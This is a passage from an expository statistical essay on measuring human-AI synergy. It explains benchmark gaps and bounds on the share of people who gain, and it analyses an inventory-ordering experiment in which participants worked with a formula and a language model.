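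On photographs that the AI got right, participants whose overconfidence was one standard deviation higher gained 2.5 points less from its help. Less confident participants seemed to be harmed more when the AI was wrong, as expected if they deferred to it too readily, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The smaller gain among overconfident participants fits a hypothesis proposed in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) that people who overestimate themselves rely less on an AI than people who judge themselves accurately.

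The evidence on experts is weaker. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same measures to the 227 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment, counting a judgment as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the average opinion of five specialists. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists with similar solo accuracy, a one-standard-deviation better match between confidence and accuracy was associated with a 0.49-point larger gain from AI (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). The interval included zero under two other measures of that match. The analysis is also correlational, so it doesn't show that correcting a radiologist's confidence would increase the benefit.

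None of this directly tests whether people who are strong at the task ignore the AI. Caplin and colleagues chose photographs on which the AI would beat most people, which left few participants with good reason to ignore it.

The invented example shows how much these departures matter. If people take the AI's answer on a random share of cases and keep their own on the rest, their score lies between their solo score and the AI's, so nobody can show synergy. If the weaker half adopts the AI's answer on half of the cases, they score 65 instead of 70. If the stronger half does the same, they score 75 instead of 80.

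| Behavior | Weaker half | Stronger half | Average | CE | Average CE_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak adopt fully, strong ignore | 70 | 80 | 75 | +5 | 0 |
| Weak adopt on half of cases, strong ignore | 65 | 80 | 72.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Both adopt on half of cases | 65 | 75 | 70 | 0 | −5 |
| Weak adopt on 20% of cases, strong on 50% | 62 | 75 | 68.5 | −1.5 | −6.5 |

In the second row, partial adoption halves CE but leaves it positive, even though the weaker half now scores 5 points below its own benchmark. CE can therefore be positive even when people score below their own benchmarks on average.

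The other rows show that a selection effect depends on weak people adopting the AI's answers more often than strong people do. In this example, CE equals 5 points multiplied by the difference between the two adoption rates. When the rates are equal, CE is zero, whether everyone adopts on 10% of cases or on 90%. When overconfident weak people adopt less often than modest strong people, CE is negative. How adoption varies with skill therefore has to be measured in real experiments, and we can't assume a selection effect whenever CE is positive.

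The last row also has the same CE, −1.5, and the same average CE_i, −6.5, as the earlier example in which the weaker half rose to 75 and the stronger half fell to 62. Half the people showed synergy in that example but nobody does here, so these two averages are not enough to distinguish the two groups.

### Group averages and individual effects

Drawing conclusions about individuals from a group average is a common error in statistics, and one form of it is called the ecological fallacy. *Description, prediction and causation*, a review of research methods, explains that the average effect of a treatment describes each person only if the effect is the same for everyone. Researchers usually can't check this, because they can't observe the same person with and without the treatment at the same time.

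With a selection effect, CE can also be positive when nobody beats their own benchmark, because CE is not the mean of the individual-level effects. Suppose that, in the original example, the weaker half scores 68 with the AI and the stronger half scores 78. The average is 73 and CE is +3, yet every person scores 2 points below their own benchmark. This can't happen in an ordinary drug trial, where the average effect is the mean of the patients' individual effects, so a positive true average effect means at least one patient benefited. It can't happen with augmentation either, since if people score higher on average with the AI than alone, at least one person must have improved.

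A closer medical parallel is a comparison of several treatments. *Why statistical inference from clinical trials is likely to generate false and irreproducible results* warns that the treatment with the best average may not be best for even a single patient. It describes a drug that gives half the patients 2 units of benefit and the other half none. Suppose a second drug gives 2 units only to the other half, and a third gives everyone 1.5 units. The third drug has the highest average, 1.5 against 1 for each of the others, but every patient would do better on one of the other two. Likewise, working with the AI can have a better average than either working alone or simply following the AI, even when each person would do better with one of those two.

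Averaging CE_i instead of calculating CE removes this further problem, because the mean of individual-level effects can be positive only if at least one person has a positive effect. A positive mean does not show how many people benefited, or which ones. Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*, argue that psychologists who want to make claims about individuals should examine how many people in their samples show an effect. For synergy, that means estimating the share of people whose CE_i is above zero.

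## Individual-level synergy and the share of people who show it

CE_i is b_i − a_i, a person's score with AI minus their own benchmark. To count the people with a positive CE_i, a researcher needs both values for each person. An experiment with separate groups gives only a_i for the people who worked alone and only b_i for the people who had the AI, so the researcher can't calculate CE_i for anyone. Baek and colleagues treat this as a missing-data problem.

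The AI's own score is the same for everyone, so the researcher can calculate a benchmark for each person who worked alone by taking the larger of that person's score and the AI's. The solo group therefore shows how benchmarks vary, and the other group shows how scores with AI vary. If people were assigned to the groups at random, both distributions describe the same population, and the researcher can use them to estimate the average CE_i and set limits on the share of people who gained.

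### The average effect from two separate groups

The mean of a set of differences equals the difference between the two means:

average CE_i = mean of b_i − mean of a_i

For the average, it therefore doesn't matter that the a's and the b's come from different people. Suppose an AI scores 70, five people work alone, and five other people work with the AI:

| | | | | | | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
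| Solo scores | 60 | 66 | 72 | 76 | 80 | 70.8 |
| Benchmarks of the same five people | 70 | 70 | 72 | 76 | 80 | 73.6 |
| Scores with AI of five other people | 68 | 74 | 75 | 78 | 82 | 75.4 |

This example assumes that each group of five represents the whole population perfectly, so chance doesn't affect the results. People alone average 70.8, slightly more than the AI, so CE is 75.4 − 70.8 = 4.6. The average individual-level effect is 75.4 − 73.6 = 1.8. The remaining 2.8 points of CE are the benchmark gap.

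An average of 1.8 could come from a small gain for everyone, or from large gains for a few people and losses for the rest. The table doesn't show which, because the person who scored 68 with the AI is not the person who scored 60 alone, and could have had any of the five benchmarks.

### A lower bound on the share who gained

Baek and colleagues show that the two distributions still guarantee a minimum share of people with a positive CE_i. Their proof uses the *cumulative distribution* of each set of scores, which gives the share of people at or below any score t, written F_a(t) for benchmarks and F_b(t) for scores with AI. In the example, three of the five benchmarks are 73 or lower, so F_a(73) is 60%. Only one of the five scores with AI is 73 or lower, so F_b(73) is 20%.

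The proof has four steps:

1. Pick any score t. A person whose benchmark is at or below t, and whose score with AI is above t, has beaten their benchmark. The share of people with a positive CE_i is therefore at least as large as the share who meet both conditions.
2. The share who meet the first condition is F_a(t), which the solo group reveals. The share who meet the second is 1 − F_b(t), which the AI group reveals.
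3. Neither group reveals how many people meet both conditions, but the *Fréchet inequality* gives a minimum. It states that the share of people who meet two conditions is at least the sum of the two separate shares minus 1. Here that minimum is F_a(t) + [1 − F_b(t)] − 1, or F_a(t) − F_b(t).
4. This holds for every t, so the researcher can use whichever t gives the highest minimum:

share with CE_i > 0 ≥ max over t of [F_a(t) − F_b(t)]

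The example illustrates the Fréchet inequality. At a score of 73, 60% of people would beat their benchmark with any score above 73, and 80% of people do score above 73 with the AI. The other 20% fail the second condition. Even if all of them belong to the 60%, at least 40% of people meet both conditions.

On a graph of the two cumulative distributions, the bound is the largest vertical gap by which the benchmark curve lies above the curve for scores with AI. Statisticians call this gap the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and often use it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. For the example, the whole calculation fits in a table:

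| Score t | Benchmarks at or below t | Scores with AI at or below t | F_a(t) − F_b(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0% | 20% | −20 |
| 70 | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| 72 | 60% | 20% | +40 |
| 74 | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| 75 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 76 | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| 78 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80 | 100% | 80% | +20 |
| 82 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest gap is 40 percentage points, so at least 40% of people beat their own benchmark.

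Any gain counts here, whether it is a hundredth of a point or ten points. Baek and colleagues therefore prove the result for any minimum gain δ, by comparing F_a(t) with F_b(t + δ) instead of F_b(t). For gains of more than 3 points, the gap in the example is largest at a score of 70. Forty percent of benchmarks are at or below 70, and 20% of scores with AI are at or below 73, so at least 20% of people (40% minus 20%) gained more than 3 points.

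Unlike CE, the bound also gives the right answer in the earlier example of a selection effect. Half of the benchmarks there are 70 and half are 80, and the scores with AI are the same. The two curves therefore coincide, so the guaranteed share is zero, although CE is +5.

### The mirror bound on the share who lost

Baek and colleagues state the bound only for gains, but the same argument works with a and b exchanged. A person whose score with AI is at or below t, and whose benchmark is above t, has fallen below their benchmark. The shares who meet these two conditions are F_b(t) and 1 − F_a(t). By the Fréchet inequality, at least F_b(t) − F_a(t) of people meet both, so:

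share with CE_i < 0 ≥ max over t of [F_b(t) − F_a(t)]

The lower bound on the share of people who lost is the largest gap in the other direction, where the curve for scores with AI lies above the benchmark curve. In the example, that happens only between 68 and 70, where the gap is 20 percentage points. At least 20% of people lost, because one person in five scored 68 with the AI and nobody's benchmark is below 70. Together, the two bounds mean that between 40% and 80% of people gained.

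Medical statisticians are particularly interested in losses, and *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives bounds on the fraction of people whom a treatment leaves worse off. For a hospital considering an AI, falling below the benchmark is a milder kind of harm. The person who scored 68 with the AI may have scored 60 without it. That person would then have improved with the AI, but the hospital would have done better still by using the AI alone.

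### What "tight" means

A bound is *tight* if no better guarantee is possible from the same information. The middle column below shows that 40% is tight in the example, because it matches benchmarks to scores with AI so that exactly 40% of people gain. The last column matches the same scores so that only 20% of people lose, which shows that the mirror bound is also tight.

| Benchmark | Score with AI if as few as possible gained | Score with AI if as few as possible lost |
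|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78 (+8) | 74 (+4) |
| 70 | 82 (+12) | 75 (+5) |
| 72 | 68 (−4) | 78 (+6) |
| 76 | 74 (−2) | 82 (+6) |
| 80 | 75 (−5) | 68 (−12) |
| Average CE_i | +1.8 | +1.8 |

Both columns contain the same five scores with AI and have the same average effect. An experiment with separate groups would produce identical data in both cases, however many people took part. In one case, most people would have done better by relying on whichever was stronger, themselves or the AI. In the other, four out of five did better with the AI than they or the AI could have done alone.

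The general proof builds the middle column for any pair of distributions. If the largest gap between the curves is 40%, for example, the proof sets aside the lowest 40% of benchmarks and the highest 40% of scores with AI, then pairs the rest in order, lowest with lowest. Because the gap never exceeds 40%, each of these scores is no higher than the benchmark it is paired with, so none of these people gain. The first part of the proof shows that at least 40% must gain, so exactly the 40% set aside do.

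A tight bound can still be far below the true share. Suppose ten people have benchmarks of 70, 71 and so on up to 79, and each gains one point with the AI, so their scores with AI run from 71 to 80. The two curves are never more than 10 percentage points apart, so the bound guarantees only that at least 10% gained, although everyone did. The bound is still tight, because the same scores would arise if nine people exactly matched their benchmarks and the person with a benchmark of 70 rose to 80. Small gains that many people share are therefore the hardest to detect this way.

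### Where the bound comes from

The mathematics is much older than the research on AI advice. Andrey Kolmogorov asked what limits one can place on the distribution of the sum of two random quantities when one knows only the distribution of each. Makarov (1981), in *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables*, gave the exact limits, and Ludger Rüschendorf found them independently at about the same time. The result extends to differences because, as *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) explains, subtracting a quantity is the same as adding its negative.

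Fan and Park (2006), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, brought the limits for differences to experiments in which one group receives a treatment and another doesn't. Let F_1 be the cumulative distribution of outcomes with the treatment and F_0 the distribution without it. In their formula, the share of people whose effect is zero or negative can be at most

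1 + min over y of [F_1(y) − F_0(y)]

Everyone else must have benefited, so the share who benefited is at least 1 minus this expression, which equals the largest value of F_0(y) − F_1(y). This is the same bound as in Baek and colleagues' paper if scores with AI are the treated outcomes and benchmarks are the untreated ones. They prove it from scratch and cite neither Makarov nor Fan and Park. Their contribution is to replace the untreated outcome with each person's benchmark, which turns a bound on the share who show augmentation into a bound on the share who show synergy.

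That substitution gives everyone who is weaker than the AI the same benchmark, the AI's score. Zhang and Richardson (2024) found in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* that one of Fan and Park's two limits is not the best possible when many people share a value. In their example, outcomes can be 0, 1 or 2. Without the treatment, 50% of people would score 2, and with it, 70% score 0. By the Fréchet inequality, at least 20% of people must drop from 2 to 0, but Fan and Park's formula gives a minimum of zero.

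The limit behind Baek and colleagues' bound is not the faulty one. Zhang and Richardson prove that it's the best possible for any distributions, including ones that pile up. The correction concerns the smallest share of people who failed to gain, a group that includes those who exactly matched their benchmark:

share with CE_i ≤ 0 ≥ max over t of [F_b(t) − share of benchmarks strictly below t]

This matters for the selection effect, where everyone matches the benchmark. Because the two curves coincide there, the mirror bound does not guarantee that anyone lost, and by itself it would allow everyone to have gained. The corrected formula rules that out. Half of the people scored 70 with the AI, and the benchmark is never below 70, so at least half failed to gain. The true share of gainers could be anywhere from zero to 50%. It is zero if the selection explanation is right, and 50% if the weaker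 half rose from 60 to 80 while the stronger half fell from 80 to 70.

### How to narrow the range

Ranges like these can be too wide to be very useful. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) applied Fan and Park's method to pawnshop loans and found that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefited on one outcome.

More information about each person can narrow the range. Fan and Park calculate the bounds separately for people with similar characteristics and then average them, which usually gives tighter limits than pooling everyone. Suppose all ten people in the earlier example took a short test beforehand. The two people with the lowest test scores in the solo group scored 60 and 66 alone, and the two with the lowest test scores in the AI group scored 74 and 75 with the AI. Among these low scorers, every benchmark is 70 and every score with AI is higher, so all of them must have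 gained. The other three people in each group have benchmarks of 72, 76 and 80 and scores with AI of 68, 78 and 82. The largest gap between those curves is one third, so at least one third of them must have gained. The guaranteed share is now 40% × 1 + 60% × 1/3 = 60%, instead of 40%. A test that takes a few minutes could therefore narrow the range more than adding many participants would.

The alternative is to assume something about how people's benchmarks and their scores with AI are related. The pawnshop study also reports results under *rank invariance*, the assumption that people would keep the same order with and without the treatment. In the example, this would match the lowest benchmark with the lowest score with AI, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Four people would then have gained between 2 and 4 points, and one would have lost 2. This answer is precise, but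 it depends entirely on rank invariance, which fails if some weaker people use an AI much more skillfully than stronger ones do.

### The inventory experiment

Baek and colleagues developed the bound for an experiment on ordering stock. In a classroom, 69 participants played a web-based game in which they managed the stock of a fashion product over many periods, with demand taken from real sales data. In each period, they saw a description of the product, the stock on hand and on its way, and recent demand, then decided how much to order. Each sale earned a fixed profit, and each item left over at the end of a period cost money to store. The score was the total profit divided by the maximum possible profit, which would come from meeting all demand with no stock ever left over. A loss counted as zero.

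The game had three products. Swimwear orders arrived immediately, and blazer orders arrived one period later. Trouser orders had a 75% chance of arriving one period later and otherwise never arrived. Participants were not told when an order went missing.

Two kinds of automatic advice were available. One was a standard ordering formula from operations research, which estimates demand from past sales and orders up to a target level. The other was a language model that saw the formula's recommendation, could overrule it, and explained its reasoning. Participants played in three modes:

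- In mode A, they saw the formula's recommendation and placed the order.
- In mode B, they saw the formula's recommendation and the language model's recommendation and reasoning, and placed the order.
- In mode C, the language model placed the orders, and every four periods the participant could send it written guidance.

Each participant was supposed to play each product once and each mode once, with products and modes paired at random. Some ran out of time or stopped for other reasons, so the experiment produced 187 of a possible 207 plays, or about 21 for each combination of product and mode.

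| Who placed the orders | Mean score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 | none (always gives the same result) |
| Person with the formula (mode A) | 0.466 | ±0.025 |
| Language model with the formula | 0.482 | ±0.007 |
| Person with the formula and the language model (mode B) | 0.534 | ±0.020 |
| Language model with a person's guidance (mode C) | 0.464 | ±0.018 |

Scores were highest in mode B. After adjusting for differences between participants and between products, Baek and colleagues estimate that mode B raised scores by 0.0675 over mode A (standard error 0.0185, one-sided p = 0.00025) and by 0.0722 over mode C (standard error 0.0177, two-sided p = 0.00012). People in mode B also outscored the language model working alone (one-sided p = 0.000009). The researchers preregistered their hypotheses.

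The synergy calculation counts mode A as the person alone, although participants in that mode had the formula's help. It counts the language model with the formula as the AI alone, and mode B as the person with AI. The mean score with AI was 0.5338 and the benchmark was 0.4842, so CE, the difference between them, was 0.0496 (one-sided p = 0.0001). People with the language model scored about 10% above the benchmark.

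The benchmark of 0.4842 is slightly higher than both of the averages it should come from, 0.466 for people and 0.482 for the language model. Baek and colleagues probably took the larger of the two scores for each product and then averaged the three results. If so, people in mode A outscored the language model on average on at least one product. This method makes CE slightly smaller than it would be if they had averaged over products first, and it makes CE the same kind of average as the individual-level effects below.

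### How many participants showed synergy

For each product, Baek and colleagues estimated the average CE_i and the minimum share of people with a positive CE_i:

| Product | Average CE_i | 95% confidence interval | Minimum share with CE_i > 0 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% |
| Blazer | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% |
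| Trousers | 0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% |

The average effect is clearly above zero only for swimwear. For the other two products, the data are compatible with an average gain, an average loss or no effect.

The mean of the three average effects is about 0.019, compared with a CE of 0.0496. Baek and colleagues don't make this comparison, which is calculated from their published figures. The difference of 0.030 is the benchmark gap averaged over the three products, so about three fifths of the headline effect is not evidence that anyone beat their own benchmark. If the errors for the three products are independent, the 95% interval around 0.019 runs from roughly −0.005 to 0.044. The experiment gives strong evidence of a population-level effect, but only weak evidence that the average person showed synergy.

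The minimum shares are more encouraging, with Baek and colleagues concluding that at least 30% to 60% of people showed synergy, depending on the product. They point out that the true shares may be much higher. The true shares may also be lower than these estimates, because the confidence intervals start at 12% for the blazer and 15.6% for the trousers, and the largest gap between two curves tends to come out too large by chance in groups of about 21. *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects and its confidence sets* (Fan and Park, 2009) proposes corrected estimates for such bounds, but Baek and colleagues don't use them.

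The intervals come from a *bootstrap*, in which the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from their data and recalculated the bound each time. Fan and Park warn that the ordinary bootstrap may be unreliable for these bounds, for example when the true gap between the curves is zero, which is the possibility that someone looking for synergy wants to rule out.

The blazer results show why the average and the share should be reported together. The average effect was slightly negative, yet at least 30% of people in the sample must have gained. If both estimates are right, other people must have fallen below their benchmarks by enough to outweigh these gains.

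The paper's results can also be used to estimate a rough upper limit for the blazer. The language model did well on this product, and 70% of participants in mode A scored no higher than it did. The two curves are never more than 30.2 percentage points apart, so at least about 40% of participants in mode B also scored no higher than the model. None of these people can have beaten their benchmark, which is never below the model's score. Between about 30% and 60% of the people in the sample therefore showed synergy on the blazer.

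### When people overrode the language model

To find out what people contributed, Baek and colleagues compared the orders in mode B with the language model's recommendations in each period and read the guidance that participants wrote in mode C. Participants departed from the recommendations mainly in three situations.

The first was a sudden change in demand. Orders often moved away from the recommendation right after a spike, as though participants saw something in the latest sales that the model had missed or underweighted. In mode C, several participants playing the swimwear game told the model that demand had fallen and it should order cautiously.

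Another was the change of season. For the blazer, participants ordered less than the model recommended during the summer and more as autumn approached. In their guidance, one participant asked the model to be conservative for summer but not to "understock in autumn".

The clearest pattern came from the lost trouser orders, which the formula kept counting as stock on its way, so it recommended ordering too little. The language model could correct this error, and sometimes did in a separate test without people. There, the formula counted 936 strap tops as on their way and recommended ordering none. The model inferred that several shipments would never arrive, calculated the real figure as 390, and ordered 210 more. But it didn't always detect the lost orders. In the later periods of the trousers game, participants consistently ordered more than the model recommended, and some in mode C told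 it to ignore all stock in transit.

Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the language model contribute the same kind of reasoning about context, but make different enough mistakes to catch some of each other's. This could plausibly explain how someone could beat both their own score and the model's, but the evidence is indirect. The comparison averages over participants, so it shows when the group as a whole departed from the advice, but not whether the people who departed from it earned more as a result or were the ones who beat their benchmarks. The average CE_i could still be zero for the trousers, where the reason for overriding the model is easiest to understand.

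Mode C also complicates the explanation. Participants in that mode recognized the same problems and described them to the model in plain words, but the mean score was 0.464, no better than the 0.482 the model achieved without guidance. They could intervene only every four periods, and the model had to turn their comments into orders. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model, or a better way of passing on guidance, might narrow the gap between modes B and C or reverse it.

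## When a measured gain is luck or an artefact of the baseline

Participants in the inventory experiment played each product at most once, so every score behind the estimates of CE_i came from a single play. Someone who beats the benchmark once may be able to do it regularly, or may have been lucky. A person's *ability* in a given mode is the score they would average over many comparable plays. An *outcome* is the score from one play, which is that average plus or minus luck. A person has the ability to exceed the benchmark only if their average with the AI is higher than both their solo average and the AI's average. Because luck won't carry over, a manager deciding who should work with the AI next season needs to know each person's ability.

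### Lucky advice

The AI-alone score is an average over 100 runs per product, but a participant who follows the language model gets only one run. The calculation below is new, not from the paper, and shows how this difference can affect the paper's bound.

Suppose an AI scores 65 or 75 on any single run with equal probability, for an average of 70. Seventy percent of people are weaker than the AI and adopt all of its advice. The other 30% would score 80 on their own, and they ignore its advice.

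| | Share of people | Benchmark | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, good run | 35% | 70 | 75 |
| Weaker, bad run | 35% | 70 | 65 |
| Stronger | 30% | 80 | 80 |
| Average | | 73 | 73 |

Nobody in this example adds anything to the AI's advice, but half of the adopters beat the AI's average because they got a lucky run. At a score of 70, the two cumulative distributions are 70% and 35%, so the bound implies that at least 35% of people gained, and the mirror bound implies that at least 35% lost. Both are true of the outcomes, but over many plays everyone would average exactly their own benchmark. The bound would still be 35% if runs scored 69.9 or 70.1, because it counts any gain, however small.

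The blazer results look much like this. In that game, 70% of participants in mode A scored at or below the language model's average, and the bound was 30.2%. If those 70% had adopted the advice in mode B and everyone else had ignored it, luck alone would have produced a bound of about 35%. Following and ignoring the model would therefore be enough to explain the blazer figure, although Baek and colleagues take their bounds as evidence that a substantial share of participants neither simply followed the model nor ignored it.

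If good and bad runs are equally common, luck of this kind can make at most half of people appear to gain. The swimwear estimate of 60.5% is above that limit, but its confidence interval extends down to 36%. The trousers estimate of 35.9% is below the limit, and the limit may not apply to trousers, because the model detected the lost orders only some of the time. If the model scored 75 in eight runs out of ten and 50 in the other two, its average would be 70, and 80% of the people who copied it would beat that average.

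A partial remedy is to count only gains too large to be luck, using the minimum gain δ in Baek and colleagues' theorem. In the table, nobody gains more than 5 points, so the bound for gains above 5 is zero. If the AI's runs follow a bell curve, setting δ at two standard deviations reduces the false 35% to at most 1.6%, but it also excludes real gains smaller than δ.

### How much identical runs vary

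The objection applies only if players received different runs of the model, and the design of the game makes this almost certain. In each period, the program sent the model the player's current stock, the orders on the way, recent demand, and any notes the model had recorded in earlier periods, so players who had ordered different amounts got different advice. An early mistake could also persist through the notes. In a separate test without people, the model treated one period's demand of 145 as a lasting increase, although it was a chance high in a series that averaged about 100. The model recorded the supposed increase in its notes and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, when actual demand was 115.

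The model's mean score over 300 plays had a published 95% margin of error of ±0.007, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 for a single play. Some of that variation may come from differences between products. If it is mostly luck, about one play in five would beat the model's average by more than 0.048, the average individual-level effect for swimwear.

AI systems that write software over many steps, called *agents*, are similarly variable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Depending on the agent and its settings, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the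 text, and these differences grew into different approaches to the problem.

An average over 500 tasks hides most of the luck on any single task. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on more than a third of the tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

One season of ordering swimwear is more like a single task than like 500. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and language model 52 times. In the median pairing, identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107 in AUC, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the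 time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These agents worked without people, so the results show how variable an AI's work can be, but not how much of that variation reaches the person it advises.

Researchers can remove this luck by showing everyone the same prepared advice, as Bansal and colleagues did in an experiment that *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* re-analyzes. Anyone who adopts all of the advice then scores exactly what the AI scored. This isn't possible when people chat with a model, because the answers depend on what they type. For its own chat data, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* estimates how well each model does alone by running it 50 times on every question. That makes the benchmark accurate, but the answers a person gets in a single conversation can still be better or worse than the model's average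 by chance.

Advice about stock can't be prepared in advance either, because it depends on the player's earlier orders. But researchers can look at what people did with the advice as well as at their scores. Participants in mode B sometimes overrode the advice, so they were not all simply adopting it.

Because demand and deliveries in the game are fixed in advance, a researcher could test directly whether the overrides helped. The researcher could return to the moment of an override, place the participant's order, and let the model finish the season 100 times, then do the same with the order the model had recommended. Comparing the average results would give the value of the override without the luck in the later advice. An override can also help because demand happens to rise, so the researcher would need to average over many overrides.

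### Why luck doesn't raise the average

Luck in the AI's advice makes the share of people who gained look larger, but it doesn't raise the average individual-level effect. The benchmark uses the AI's mean score, so the gains from good runs and the losses from bad runs cancel, even if one kind of run is more common. Both columns of the table average 73. In a small group, more people may get good runs than bad ones, but the confidence interval allows for that.

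The positive average effect for swimwear therefore survives this objection. The evidence is still modest, because Baek and colleagues calculated a confidence interval for each of three products, and if the true effect were zero for all three, at least one interval would lie entirely above zero about 7% of the time.

Medical researchers have a similar reason to prefer averages. Drug trials sometimes label a patient a "responder" if their outcome passes a threshold. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a paper on Alzheimer's disease, warns that a trivial benefit can push patients already near the threshold past it. The difference in responder rates may then look important even though the drug did very little for anyone. The paper considers the difference between group means a more accurate guide to the average effect.

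Luck in people's solo scores works in the opposite direction, making the average individual-level effect look too small. Suppose a person is equally likely to score 60 or 80 alone, and the AI averages 70. The person also averages 70, so their true benchmark, the higher of the two averages, is 70. If the person's solo score is measured only once, the AI's 70 replaces a 60 but not an 80, so the measured benchmark is either 70 or 80 and averages 75. If this person averages 72 with the AI, the true effect is +2 but the expected estimate is −3.

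This bias can be large when people answer only a few questions alone. In the main data behind *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, participants began with three solo questions. Someone with a 55.5% chance on each question, the average for people alone, has a 17% chance of getting all three right and appearing better than GPT-4o. The measured benchmark for such people would average about 76%, when the true one is GPT-4o's 71%. The researchers make no claims about particular individuals, because three questions are too few to measure one person's ability. With 30 questions, the standard deviation of a solo score would fall from 29 points to 9.

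CE avoids this problem because it averages people's solo scores before comparing them with the AI's. The benchmark gap therefore includes luck as well as differences in skill. If part of the gap in the inventory experiment was luck in the solo plays, people's average ability to exceed their benchmarks was higher than the estimated 0.019, though the published results don't show by how much.

### Measuring each person more than once

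More participants would make the average more precise, but would not show which people can exceed their benchmark. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* illustrates the problem with a simulated trial of 30 patients who receive either an antidepressant or a placebo. Improvement varies within both groups, and the groups overlap, so some of the patients who improved most on the drug might have improved as much without it. Ranking the patients on the drug by improvement therefore doesn't show whom it helped more.

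*Response heterogeneity* explains that a claim about how a treatment affects a particular person requires observing that person with that treatment repeatedly. In a *repeated crossover trial*, each patient receives both the drug and the placebo more than once. If the difference between drug and placebo is consistent for one patient and not for another, it is probably not luck. Such trials are rare because they are slow, expensive, and may be unethical. They also assume that the effect of one treatment wears off before the next begins, which may not be true of psychological therapies or of working with an AI. A person who learns a better way to order stock from the model's explanations will still know it when playing alone.

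The number of plays needed is feasible. If a person's results vary from play to play with a standard deviation of 0.06, as the language model's seem to, distinguishing a true gain of 0.05 from zero would take about twelve plays with the AI and twelve without. Each play would need a different product, because players would remember the demand, and differences between products would increase the number of plays needed.

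Researchers can also combine data on one person with data on everyone else. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* discusses this approach for repeated trials in single patients, where doctors can use both a patient's own results and the other patients' average. It adds that characteristics known in advance might help identify who responds more strongly.

### What "human alone" includes

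Repeated plays wouldn't fix an unsuitable baseline. In the inventory experiment, people counted as working alone even though they had help from the ordering formula. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because it resembles normal practice in many companies, where software recommends an order and a manager decides. Their CE therefore measures what people and a language model achieve together when both already have the formula, and doesn't compare people with and without automated advice.

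Everyone played with the formula, so its effect on CE is unknown. If it helped people, a group without it would have scored lower, and CE measured against that group would be at least as large as the published 0.0496. But the formula may have misled people, especially on the trousers, where it ignored the lost orders. For CE to disappear, people would have had to score about 0.05 higher on average without the formula than with it. That seems unlikely across all three products but possible for the trousers.

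The AI-alone baseline involves a similar choice. In the game, the formula advised the language model. Baek and colleagues also tested the reverse arrangement without people, in which the model forecast demand and the formula calculated the order. The game's arrangement scored higher overall, but the reverse did better when deliveries were reliable. On real products that arrived immediately, as the swimwear did, the reverse scored 0.642 against 0.554 when storing an item for one period cost as much as the profit from selling one, but the two scored about the same when storage was cheaper. Depending on the storage costs in the game, the reverse arrangement might therefore have set a higher benchmark for swimwear, the only product with a clearly positive average effect.

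In medical experiments, the human-alone baseline can be a separate group's answers or the participants' own first answers. In the kidney trial, the first answers were right much less often than the separate group's. People who know that advice is coming may put less effort into a first answer, which would lower the baseline and make the AI appear more helpful. A low human baseline doesn't affect CE when the AI outscores both baselines, as GPT-5 did, but it can when people outperform the AI.

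Researchers can fix this by including a group that works with no automated help, alongside any group that represents normal practice, and by testing the best available version of the AI on its own. They can then report CE against each named baseline.

### Choosing the better baseline from noisy scores

Even with suitable baselines, researchers can only estimate the two average scores, and taking the larger estimate tends to overstate the benchmark. Suppose people alone and the AI both truly average 70, but the estimate for people is equally likely to be 67 or 73. The benchmark is then 70 or 73, which averages 71.5, so CE is 1.5 points too low on average. The error is largest when the two scores are close, and almost disappears when one is clearly higher. The inventory experiment's margins of error suggest that this error reduced CE by at most about 0.009 per product.

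Choosing the baseline in advance can cause the opposite error. If a small pilot study suggests that the AI is better than people, a researcher may use only the AI's performance alone as the benchmark for people working with AI. If people alone are actually better than the AI, that benchmark is too low and CE is too high.

A researcher can avoid choosing a baseline by claiming synergy only if people with AI score significantly higher than both people alone and the AI alone. Because both tests must succeed, running two doesn't increase the risk of a false claim. The inventory experiment passes both tests easily, so its population-level effect is not a result of picking the wrong baseline from noisy scores.

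### Other people and other cases

Those tests show what would probably happen if other people played the same three games. The result might be different for another blazer, or for the same blazer in a year with different weather.

The 95% interval for the average individual-level effect, about −0.005 to 0.044, reflects only the uncertainty about participants. By a rough calculation, it would run from about −0.06 to 0.09 if the three products were a random sample of all products. Three products are too few to show whether the average person would exceed their benchmark on others.

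Adding participants would not help much. If the effect of the AI varies both between people and between cases, the uncertainty of its average is approximately:

variance of the average = (variance between people ÷ number of people) + (variance between cases ÷ number of cases)

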